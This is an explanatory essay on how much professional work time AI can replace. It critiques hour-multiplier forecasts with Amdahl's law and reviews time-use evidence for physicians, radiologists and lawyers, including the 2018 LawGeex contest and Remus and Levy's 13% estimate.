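# How much of professional work time AI can replace

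## The hour-multiplier argument and what it assumes

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change professional employment often rely on an hour multiplier, which is the ratio of an AI system's speed to a person's, or of the hours the system can run to the hours a person works. Forecasters treat this ratio as the number of workers whose work the system can do. If software drafts a memo ten times faster than a lawyer, for example, they conclude that it does the work of ten lawyers. Labour economists usually start with the tasks that make up a job and the weight of each task, and they tend to arrive at far smaller numbers. For the same software and job, the two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred.

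### The contract-review contest of 2018

In February 2018 LawGeex, a company that sells contract-review software, announced that its product had beaten 20 experienced US-trained lawyers at finding risks in five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). According to LawGeex's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), the software took 26 seconds, while the lawyers took between 51 and 156 minutes, with an average of 92. The World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* described the fastest lawyer as "over 100 times slower than the AI". The ratio is about 118 for that lawyer and 212 for the average lawyer.

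Software that never stops runs 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour office week. Multiplying 100 by 4.2 makes one system equal to 420 lawyers.

Both parts of that calculation are in common use. Superlegal, the company behind the LawGeex brand, quotes the law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce on machines that "work ceaselessly around the clock, without sleep or caffeine". Peshev, in *Corporates work 40h in a week, bots work 168*, makes the comparison for business in general and estimates that companies lose 75% of the week's hours because their staff go home.

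The software was also more accurate than the average lawyer, at 94% against 85%. Prism Legal explains that these percentages are F-measures, which combine recall (the share of real issues a reviewer finds) and precision (the share of flagged issues that are real) into a single score. LawGeex reported that the best lawyer matched the software at 94%, but Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reported that two lawyers scored 95%.

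The contestants' task was narrow. Law professors and veteran lawyers listed 30 issues that might appear in a standard NDA. According to Superlegal, participants had to mark each issue from a drop-down menu, using only the definitions they were given and ignoring anything else they knew about it. They didn't have to rewrite clauses or negotiate them with the other side. Ken Adams, a contract-drafting specialist who now works for a competitor of LawGeex, pointed out in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the issues were also very broad. One of them was the presence of a no-soliciting clause. Such clauses vary considerably (some cover only hiring, others cover approaches to staff as well), so a reviewer who knows that one exists still has most of the reading to do.

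Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who collaborated on the study, thought that it understated the gain because the lawyers in the test gave the contracts their full attention, while in an office a contract sinks to the bottom of a to-do list. That is a fair point about how long clients wait, but it is much less relevant to lawyers' hours, because a waiting contract takes up almost none of them. Superlegal says that companies take a week or longer to approve an NDA, yet the average contestant needed about 18 minutes for each. Nearly all of that week is spent on something other than reading, so cutting the reading to five seconds barely shortens it. Superlegal promises to return contracts within 24 hours through its commercial service, in which legal professionals verify the reviews.

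All of this holds even if the software is capable. By September 2025, AI tools had moved from spotting issues to writing contracts. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the best of 13 tools produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best human lawyer and 56.7% for the lawyers as a group.

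### Tasks, jobs and three ways to multiply

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reviewing an NDA. A job is all the tasks an employer pays one person to do, including some that nobody would think to write down. Many tasks end in task output, which is a finished product, such as a memo or a contract draft, that one person can hand over and another can judge without knowing who made it. A reassuring phone call doesn't produce task output in this sense.

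The substitutable share, *s*, is the fraction of a worker's time spent producing output that AI could produce to an acceptable standard. Exposure is a looser measure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, however long they take. If AI can do ten of an occupation's twenty tasks, the occupation is 50% exposed by a simple count, but if those ten tasks take only four hours of a 40-hour week, *s* is 0.1.

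The hour-multiplier argument takes three forms, each with a different flaw. One multiplies AI's speed by the hours it can run and the number of copies. Another treats the share of tasks exposed to AI as the share of jobs lost. The third applies the time AI saves on a task to a whole job.

Masayoshi Son, the chairman of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, gave an example of speed times hours times copies in July 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Softbank developing autonomous AI agents* (2025) reported that Son expected AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, to be active 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, and to be at least four times as productive as humans. Taken at face value, four times the productivity and 4.2 times the hours make each agent worth about 17 people. Yet Son also estimated that SoftBank would need around 1,000 agents per person because employees have complex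 thought processes. According to heise online's *Softbank*, this is the number needed to replace each employee. So even in Son's account, an agent that works faster and longer than a person does not replace one, and the number of agents needed is about 17,000 times what their speed and hours imply.

*Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who similarly imagines millions of copies of a future model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

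*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, does this kind of count more carefully. It starts from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 80 million "digital workers".

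But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the estimate falls to the equivalent of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It warned that this did not mean 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because the count covers only tasks that AI can already do.

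Later work by the same group gives higher counts and a reason to be cautious about them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. It also lists a July 2026 argument by Phil Trammell that the gains from millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and combined.

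The misreading of exposure appears mostly in retellings. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a figure of 11.7% from their Iceberg Index, an exposure measure. AI Agent Store's *Artificial Intelligence Agents Reshape Global Workforce This Week* (2025) reported that AI can already do the work of 11.7% of American workers, "roughly 151 million". But 151 million is close to the size of the entire US workforce, and 11.7% of that would be about 18 million.

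Even without the slip, headcount can't be inferred from exposure. The MIT economist Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that exposure "is not a sufficient statistic", meaning that it does not by itself determine what happens to a job. Autor's examples are ride-hailing, where technology replaced the drivers' expertise but not the drivers, and accounting, where it replaced supporting tasks but not the expertise.

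### Anthropic's estimate of time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sets out each step of its method for estimating job savings from task savings. The method is much more careful than assuming that if AI cuts the time for one task by 80%, it also cuts the time for the whole job by 80%, so one lawyer can now do the work of five.

The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, the company's AI model. They then had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would have needed for the work in each conversation without AI, and how many minutes the user spent on it with AI. The share of time saved is one minus the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The savings varied widely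 between tasks, with only 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

To test Claude's time estimates, Anthropic reworded the prompt and ran each version on 1,800 conversations. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. A harder test compared Claude's estimates with the recorded completion times of 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a program in which developers log their work. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

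That is respectable, given that Claude saw only a title and a description for each task. But Claude guessed too high on short tasks and too low on long ones. The check also covers only software tasks, and only half of the calculation, because Anthropic had no comparable record of how long people spend on a task when they use Claude.

To get from tasks to jobs, the researchers took task lists from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked Claude to estimate how much of the working week each task fills. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their working time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. The researchers counted any task that never appeared in the sample as having no gain. They weighted each task's gain by its share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt current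 models over ten years.

The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which Anthropic lowered in January 2026 after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. Over the decade, the original 1.8 points a year would compound to about 20% more output per hour. An 80% time saving makes a task five times faster, but the gain across the economy is much smaller, largely because people spend so much paid time on things they do not bring to Claude.

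Anthropic acknowledges that its estimate has gaps, mainly that it omits work done outside the chat. A lawyer who gets a draft from Claude may spend the next hour checking it, and the transcript usually doesn't include that time. Users may also return to the same work over several sessions, and they probably choose tasks they expect Claude to do well. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some trials in which people with AI took longer, though it adds that many of these trials tested earlier models.

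A task that AI does not speed up can become a bottleneck that limits the output of the whole job. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to drive to each house and look at it.

### Amdahl's law

The inspector's problem can be expressed as a formula, Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, raised the problem in 1967 about computers with many processors, but the formula applies to any process in which only a part gets faster.

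Let the whole job take one unit of time. The substitutable share *s* now runs *m* times faster, so it takes *s/m*. The rest, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before. That gives:

new time = (1 − *s*) + *s/m*

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s/m*]

If a lawyer spends half the week on work that software can do 100 times faster, then *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 100. The whole job now takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original time, so it goes only 1/0.505 = 1.98 times faster. Running the software all night, which raises *m* from 100 to 420, increases the speedup to 1.995. Infinitely fast software would increase it to 2, because the limit is 1/(1 − *s*), which doesn't depend on *m*.

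| Substitutable share *s* | *m* = 5 | *m* = 100 | *m* = 420 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.17 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 100 | 420 | none |

The top row uses an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, cited in the World Economic Forum's article on the contest, that 23% of legal work can be automated. At that share, software with a multiplier of 420 makes a lawyer 1.3 times as productive. For the lawyer to become 420 times as productive, even with infinitely fast software, the work it can't do could take up no more than 1/420 of the lawyer's time, which is just under six minutes in a 40-hour week.

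A defender of the multiplier can reasonably reply that Amdahl's law describes one lawyer, while firms can pool work across many. Suppose a firm has 840 lawyers who each spend half of a 40-hour week on contract review. Their reviews take 16,800 hours a week in total, which one system could handle by running around the clock at 100 times human speed. If the firm gives the system all of that work and redistributes the rest, it needs only 420 lawyers, so in that sense the system has replaced 420 people.

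But the other 420 still have a full week's work, and adding more systems does nothing to reduce it. The share of lawyers the firm could do without depends on *s*, while the multiplier determines how many machines it needs.

### What has to be true for the multiplier to work

Treating a multiplier as a headcount requires four assumptions. The boldest is that all paid time is task output, so that *s* equals one. The World Economic Forum's article noted that the contest left out two parts of a lawyer's day, briefing clients and appearing in court. Anthropic similarly notes that its own task lists largely omit relationships and tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but cannot fully write down).

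The multiplication also assumes that *c*, the time a person spends instructing the system and verifying its output, is zero. Superlegal has lawyers verify its reviews, which suggests that its customers want the output checked.

The argument also holds only if tasks are independent, so that a firm can automate one without changing how long the others take. A lawyer who reads a contract closely is also preparing to negotiate it. If software does the reading, the lawyer has to learn the contract some other way, and the negotiation takes more of the lawyer's time.

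Economists treat a related kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Autor's lecture slides present a result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for the case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs:

output gain = [1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in software would then raise total output by only about 2%. The ceiling rises with σ. For *s* = 0.5, a σ of 0.25 gives a gain of about a quarter, while a σ of 0.75 gives an eightfold gain. The result therefore depends heavily on whether clients would accept much more contract review in place of some of the advice they now get, and it seems unlikely that many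 would.

The last assumption is fixed demand. A forecaster who counts every hour saved as an hour of employment lost is assuming that clients will want the same amount of work after its price falls. But if contract review becomes nearly free, companies may start requesting it for contracts they used to sign unread, and some of those will raise questions for a lawyer.

Demand can also run out. At the pace of the 2018 contest, one system running all 168 hours of the week would review about 116,000 NDAs. Superlegal says a typical Fortune 1000 company has 20,000 to 40,000 active contracts of all kinds. At the same pace, the system would review them all in two and a half days at most, and its remaining hours that week would add no value for that company.

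### When a system does the whole job

The multiplier is valid if a system does the entire job, including any checking the job needs. In that case *s* equals one (the bottom row of the table), and the overall speed-up is *m*. Extra copies then act as extra workers, as long as there is work for them to do.

Autor's slides describe the same change for a whole economy. As long as some tasks still need people, the people who do them become more valuable as computing grows, because output depends on their work. Once automated systems can do every task, a worker adds only as much as the computing power that would otherwise do the work, and nobody would be "missed", as Autor puts it. Counting digital workers makes sense in that world, and Epoch AI says its own count becomes more directly meaningful as AI takes on a wider range of tasks. A few jobs may be close to this point already. For example,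 someone whose only duty is to mark up standard NDAs against a checklist has an *s* near one.

Most professional jobs had not reached that point in late 2026, judging by Epoch AI's attempts to hand its own work to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a rubric for quality, which is not a value of *s*. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from both companies, and none met the standard for an employee.

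The substitutable share is growing, though. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual users had given its Codex agent at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, by OpenAI's estimate. The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter test by measuring whether an agent can complete an entire freelance project, in fields such as architecture or data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. According to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the rate has since risen rapidly. Freelance projects are close to the most favourable case for the multiplier, because the client is buying a finished product, while an employer also pays for the hours in between.

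## How professional time is measured, and what the counts show

Estimating the substitutable share *s* of a job requires knowing which tasks AI could do to an acceptable standard and how much of the week those tasks fill. Benchmarks and trials provide evidence on the first. Researchers estimate the second by observing people at work, asking them to keep diaries, reading their bills and software logs, or drawing inferences from occupational surveys. Published figures for the same occupation can differ by a factor of nearly two, which is enough to change a forecast. Under Amdahl's law, a worker's maximum speed-up is 1.4 times if *s* is 0.3 and 2.5 times if *s* is 0.6.

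### Watching people work

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows someone through the working day and records when each activity starts and stops. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports 430 hours of such observation of 57 US physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on electronic health records and desk work. Records and desk work also took up 37.0% of their time in the examination room.

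The 49.2% figure is a poor estimate of *s* for doctors. Much of that time ends in written notes, but record work also includes reading a patient's history, which is partly how a doctor decides what to do. Verma, Ivanov and colleagues (2020) logged record use in Brooklyn for *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital* and found that clinicians spent 38% of it reviewing charts. AI could summarise a chart, but the doctor would still have to take in the summary.

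Individuals also differ widely from the averages. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* covers 211 visits to 23 clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US military. Record work took 35% of in-person visit time on average, but individual clinicians ranged from nearly 20% to over 50%. The practices that Sinsky and colleagues observed were high performers that had volunteered, so other practices may well divide their time differently.

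*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, July 2026) is based on observations from 2019, before doctors had language models to help with their notes. One observer followed 20 emergency physicians for a shift each, 150 hours in total. The physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift on the computer, 26.9% with patients, 15.9% talking with staff and 9.5% on the phone.

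The way Henreid and colleagues collected these figures shows where observation tends to go wrong. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside the room and counted all the time the physician spent inside as patient care. In the offices that Sinsky and colleagues visited, the same rule would have counted a good deal of typing as patient care. The observer also had to pick one dominant activity whenever a physician did two things at once, such as using the computer during a phone call. The observer left once the physician had finished with patients, though many physicians still had notes to write. People may also work differently when watched, and better categories can't correct for that.

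Work sampling is a cheaper alternative. The researcher notes what people are doing at randomly chosen moments, and the share of moments spent on an activity estimates its share of time. The typical error comes from chance. If a manager is talking with someone in 30% of 400 independent snapshots, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But an activity that takes up 1% of the week will appear in only about four snapshots. A snapshot can also be hard to classify, since a lawyer staring out of the window may be working on a contract.

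### Diaries, bills and software logs

Diaries can cover the evenings and weekends that observers miss. In the study by Sinsky and colleagues, 21 of the physicians kept diaries and reported one to two hours of extra work each night, mostly on records. The emergency physicians' software logs gave a similar figure, a median of 1.3 hours after the shift. That agreement is encouraging, but people often fill in diaries from memory and may round up or leave out work they don't think of as work. Verma and colleagues note that earlier surveys had put doctors' record use at four to six hours a day, while their own logs showed 3.8 hours.

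Billing records are plentiful and already exist, but they cover only work that someone can charge for. This limits both lawyers' timesheets and doctors' billing data. The US health system pays doctors partly by relative value units (RVUs), which measure the services they provide. In *Quantification of Non-Relative Value Unit (“non-RVU”) Generating Activities Performed by Academic Radiologists*, Long and Sereni timed 16 radiologists at the University of Massachusetts for 100 hours in late 2023 and found that they spent 54% of their time on activities that generate RVUs. Billing data would therefore have missed nearly half of the radiologists' working time.

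Software logs cover far more people than an observer can, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. But it is hard to decide when a gap between clicks means that the user has stopped working. Henreid and colleagues treated a doctor as inactive after a minute without an action. Verma and colleagues counted a minute as active if it contained more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or a set amount of mouse movement. Under either rule, a doctor who reads a long note without touching the mouse can be counted as inactive.

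Logs can also produce very different totals depending on what the researchers include:

- Verma and colleagues found that 248 physicians used records for 3.8 hours a day, or 37% of their working time.
- *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports nearly six hours of active use for every eight hours of scheduled patient care.
- *Road to Better Work-Life Balance?* reports that 317 primary care physicians worked in the record system for about nine hours a day.

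In the second figure, the six hours include work outside clinic hours and the eight hours don't, so their ratio of 75% is not a share of the working day. The nine hours in the third figure include 6 hours and 48 minutes of office visits, so it counts time with patients as time in the system. A forecaster who mistook all nine hours for paperwork would conclude that AI could take over the doctor's entire day.

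### How much of a radiologist's day goes on images

Radiologists are a useful test case because experts began predicting around 2016 that machine learning would displace much of their work, assuming that radiologists mainly read images. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013) had already tested that assumption in Vancouver. According to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013), a trained observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals for about 154 hours and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. They spent another 12.7% developing protocols for scans that other doctors had requested, and 7.1% was personal time. The remaining 43.8% included supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures, teaching, attending meetings and consulting with other physicians.

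Later counts are higher. Radiology Business describes a study by Atweh and co-authors in which observers sat with radiologists for 61 hours and recorded 52% of the time as interpretation. Interruptions the radiologists started themselves took 29%, and interruptions by other people took 18%. For a forecast in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged the Vancouver results with those of a second study and got 66.7% for performing and interpreting imaging studies.

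| Source | Basis | What counts as core work | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanoa and colleagues | 14 radiologists, about 154 hours | Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Radiology Business | 61 hours | Interpreting images | 52% |
| Long and Sereni | 16 radiologists, 100 hours | Activities that generate billing units | 54% |
| Langlotz | Average of two studies | Performing and interpreting studies | 66.7% |

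Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. Langlotz combined procedures and interpretation, while the Vancouver study counted them separately. The average also gives the single neuroradiology fellow followed in the second study as much weight as the 14 radiologists in Vancouver.

Langlotz recognised that both studies were short and leaned towards academic hospitals, and reran the forecast with interpretation at 80% of the day. The projected reduction in radiologists' hours over five years rose only from 33% to 35%, partly because AI also saves time on the other tasks in the model, including 60% of the time spent on protocols. Langlotz tried only a higher share for interpretation in this test, but the Vancouver figure suggests that a much lower one was worth trying too.

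### Turning task frequencies into hours

Observers can't follow people in hundreds of occupations, so economists often use the O*NET database. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses O*NET surveys to estimate how workers in 661 occupations divide their time.

The surveys ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if it is, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale. Bouquet and Sheffi convert each answer into a number of occurrences a year. "Never" is 0, and the seven points on the scale become 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080. Daily is 260, for example, and hourly or more is 2,080, the number of hours in a full working year. They average these numbers across the workers in an occupation to get μₖ, the expected yearly frequency of task *k*, and then divide by the total for all the occupation's tasks:

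share of task *k* = μₖ / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ)

The worked example is the farm labour contractor, whose job is largely managing people. Contractors perform their seven tasks roughly 1,960 times a year in total. Supervising workers accounts for about 471 of those, so it gets a 24% share. Employing foremen to deal with the workers gets 18%, and paying wages gets 17%.

These are shares of occurrences, however. To turn them into shares of time, each μ has to be multiplied by *d*, the time that one occurrence takes:

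time share of task *k* = μₖdₖ / (μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂ + … + μₙdₙ)

O*NET doesn't collect data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi set every duration *d* to one, assuming that every task in an occupation takes the same amount of time each time it is done.

Weighting tasks by how often they occur can badly misstate how professionals spend their time. An analyst might clear a shared mailbox every working day, which takes five minutes, and write a report every quarter, which takes a 40-hour week. The mailbox accounts for 260 of the year's 264 task occurrences, or 98%, but takes only about 22 hours. The reports take 160 hours, or 88% of the total time. If AI can write the reports but not clear the mailbox, the frequency method would estimate *s* at about 0.02 when the true figure is 0.88.

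Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare but lengthy "deep work". To test how much this matters, they labelled tasks as routine or non-routine and recalculated the shares, assuming non-routine tasks take longer. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks were assumed to take twice as long, and 56% when they were assumed to take five times as long.

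This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test gives every non-routine task the same extra length. It therefore can't capture the difference between, say, a phone call to a client and a month-long negotiation. Bouquet and Sheffi also think it unlikely that task durations within a job differ by more than a factor of ten, but the analyst's two tasks differ by a factor of 480. That example is extreme, but professional jobs often combine tasks that take minutes with tasks that take days.

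Even so, the frequency weights improve on counting tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi find that the three largest tasks make up 31% of the work in an average occupation. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so a simple count would give any three of them only 16%.

The weights also help to translate exposure figures into working time. Using a 2023 classification of what language models could speed up, Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that 15% of US labour input goes on tasks that a chatbot could make at least twice as fast. Another 42% goes on tasks that would need software built around a language model for the same gain. Together, that makes 57% of labour input exposed, but if all those tasks took exactly half as long, the saving would be 28.5% of working time, before subtracting any time spent checking the output.

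### Effective AI coverage

Another way to fill the gap in O*NET is to ask a language model how long tasks take. Anthropic got its figure of 23% for programmers' coding time this way, without observing any programmers. Its comparison with JIRA records doesn't confirm the figure, because it tested how long single tickets take, not how developers divide their week between coding, testing and meetings.

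In the comparison, Claude's guesses for short and long tasks were too close together, so time shares built from such estimates would probably give long tasks too little weight. Showing Claude ten tickets with their true times didn't help much. One measure of correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) combined Claude's estimates of duration with O*NET's frequencies to calculate "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. For each occupation, the calculation is:

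effective AI coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

The success rates come from Claude's own assessment of a sample of conversations with users. Tasks that don't appear in the sample add nothing to the total.

This measure ranks occupations differently from a simple count of tasks. Data entry workers have some of the highest effective coverage of any occupation, even though only two of their nine O*NET tasks (22%) appear in the conversations. One of those two, reading source documents and entering the data, is their largest task, and Claude usually succeeds at it. If that task filled 70% of the day and Claude succeeded 80% of the time (both numbers are invented for illustration), it alone would contribute 56 percentage points.

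Microbiologists show the opposite pattern. Half of their tasks appear in the conversations, but their most time-consuming task, hands-on research with laboratory equipment, does not.

Radiologists move up for the same reason as data entry workers. Anthropic reports high success rates on radiologists' top two tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports, and estimates that these tasks take up most of the working day. The observational counts give reason to doubt the time estimate. If the success rate were 70%, again only as an illustration, interpretation would contribute 47 points if it filled 66.7% of the day, as in Langlotz's average, but 25 points if it filled 36.4%, as in Vancouver.

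AI can also succeed at a task without saving much time. Anthropic's earlier study estimated that AI saves only 20% of the time spent checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do it quickly. So an occupation can have high coverage even if AI saves little time in it.

There are other reasons not to treat effective coverage as *s*. Users pick the tasks, so the success rates are probably too high for the job as a whole. A conversation may also match a task without replacing it. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation that maps to a teacher giving a lecture, which doesn't necessarily make the lecture shorter. But the conversations date from November 2025, and newer models would probably succeed more often and at more tasks. Better models still won't correct the errors in the time shares, which will remain until someone measures the hours.

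### Time spent and time required

Even a perfect time study would record only the time people spent, which can be quite different from the least time the work requires. The difference can bias *s* in either direction.

Suppose a doctor works 40 hours a week, 20 on records and 20 on patients and meetings, and AI could do all of the record work and nothing else. A time study would put *s* at 0.5. But if 12 of the record hours are spent copying the same facts into several forms that the clinic could merge tomorrow, the work requires only 28 hours. AI could do eight of those, so *s* is 0.29. AI could save this doctor 20 hours, as the time study shows, but merging the forms would save 12 of them without AI.

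Now suppose that the records are efficient but the other half of the week includes 12 hours of unnecessary meetings. The work again requires 28 hours, but here AI could do 20 of them, so *s* is 0.71. A time study would record the same split in both clinics, with 20 hours on records and 20 hours on everything else.

This kind of waste is easy to find in workplaces. The radiologists whom Long and Sereni timed spent 11% of their hours on IT problems. If the hospital fixed those problems and nothing else changed, the share of time that generates billing units would rise from 54% to 61%, even though the radiologists would read the same images at the same speed. In *Road to Better Work-Life Balance?*, redesigning the clinics' workflow cut one part of the physicians' working time by 8.3%, or nearly ten minutes.

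Some work is necessary but doesn't require a professional. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* describes an Australian practice where one administrative assistant took over almost 680 hours of radiologists' work in a year. The practice had more than 60 radiologists, so this saved them less than 12 hours each on average. A time study would record the same work as radiologists' work before the change and as an assistant's work after it.

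The time required can also be longer than the time spent. A doctor with a full waiting room may give each patient less attention than the case needs, and a count of the doctor's time will include only the minutes the patient got. If AI then takes over some of the notes, the doctor may use the free time to talk to patients for longer. AI would then have done part of the doctor's work without reducing the doctor's hours.

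## How lawyers spend their time

Lawyers keep better records of their time than most professionals because many of them bill by the hour. Their invoices show who worked on a matter, what they did and for how long. In 2017, two researchers used such invoices to estimate that software could cut lawyers' hours by about 13%. Their view of what software can do is out of date, but their figures for how lawyers divide their time are still useful for estimating *s*.

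### What the invoices cover

In March 2011 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software" over an article about software that sorts documents for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant material. According to *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017), many people then predicted the end of junior legal jobs without asking how much time junior lawyers spent on that work.

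Remus, a law professor, and Levy, an economist, got their data from Sky Analytics, a business that helps companies monitor their legal bills. The data covered invoices from 2012 to early 2015, and those for 2014 came to $2.31 billion. An invoice typically covers a small block of time and carries one of 114 billing codes that the American Bar Association uses to classify legal tasks. Remus and Levy grouped the codes into 13 tasks, judged how far software could automate each one, and assumed a corresponding percentage cut in lawyers' hours.

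| Task | Firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Smaller firms | Assumed cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 3.6% | 85% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | 19% |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | 4.0% | 19% |
| Case administration and management | 3.7% | 5.6% | 19% |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | 5% |
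| Legal writing | 11.4% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 9.6% | 5% |
| Other communications | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Document management | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5% |

Document drafting here means writing contracts, wills and similar documents, while legal writing means writing memos and briefs that set out the law and apply it to facts. Document review covers only discovery, so reading a company's contracts before a client buys the company counts as due diligence.

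Document review took up only 4.1% of the hours at the largest firms. It had been 6% in 2012, when a federal judge first approved the use of software for this work, so automation can't explain much of the low figure. Remus and Levy think clients had already moved the work elsewhere. By 2004 a company could hire contract lawyers to sort documents for much less than a law firm charged for its associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level.

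### How they got to 13%

The calculation multiplies each group's share of hours by the assumed cut. For the largest firms, the pooled shares in the table give:

(0.85 × 4.1%) + (0.19 × 39.7%) + (0.05 × 56.0%) = 3.5% + 7.5% + 2.8% = 13.8%

Remus and Levy used the hours for 2014 and reported 13%. The figure for smaller firms is almost the same, 13.5%, even though their lawyers spend much more time on legal writing and less on advising clients.

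For this estimate, Remus and Levy assumed that clients would want as much legal work as before, that lawyers would use the software to save time rather than to do better work, and that none of the savings had happened yet. They spread the reduction over five years, or about 2.5% a year, because law firms are slow to adopt technology. They considered that pace fast, since productivity across American business had been growing by a little less than 1.5% a year.

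The three percentages have very different origins. The 85% for document review is a judgement. Lawyers still had to train the software on a sample of documents and check the results, and it wasn't worth setting up for small cases, but Remus and Levy picked a high number to avoid underestimating the software's effect.

The 19% comes from a bank department that handled problem cheques, such as those written on closed accounts. Staff spent a lot of time searching through boxes of paper. The bank switched to digital images and reorganised the department at the same time, after which it needed 470 people for the same volume of work instead of 650, a fall of 28%. Remus and Levy credited two-thirds of that fall, or about 19%, to the images and the rest to the reorganisation.

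The 5% comes from a study of 42 medical practices that were introducing electronic records. A one-standard-deviation increase in their use was associated with a 5% rise in the services billed per clinician workday. The doctors saw more patients partly because the system made it easier to delegate work to physicians' assistants, so not all of this small gain came from time the software saved.

It is hard to see why the time lawyers spend on strategy memos should fall by the same proportion as the work of a bank's cheque department, or their time arguing in court by the same proportion as a medical practice's workload. Yet the two borrowed percentages account for 10.3 of the 13.8 points. Doubling the bank's figure to 38% would raise the total to 21%. Legal analysis and strategy, the vaguest category, matters most because it alone contributes 5.4 points. Remus and Levy call the exercise imprecise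 and accept that some readers may find it unhelpful, but they offer it as a way to make the common predictions of computers displacing lawyers more concrete.

### McKinsey's 23%

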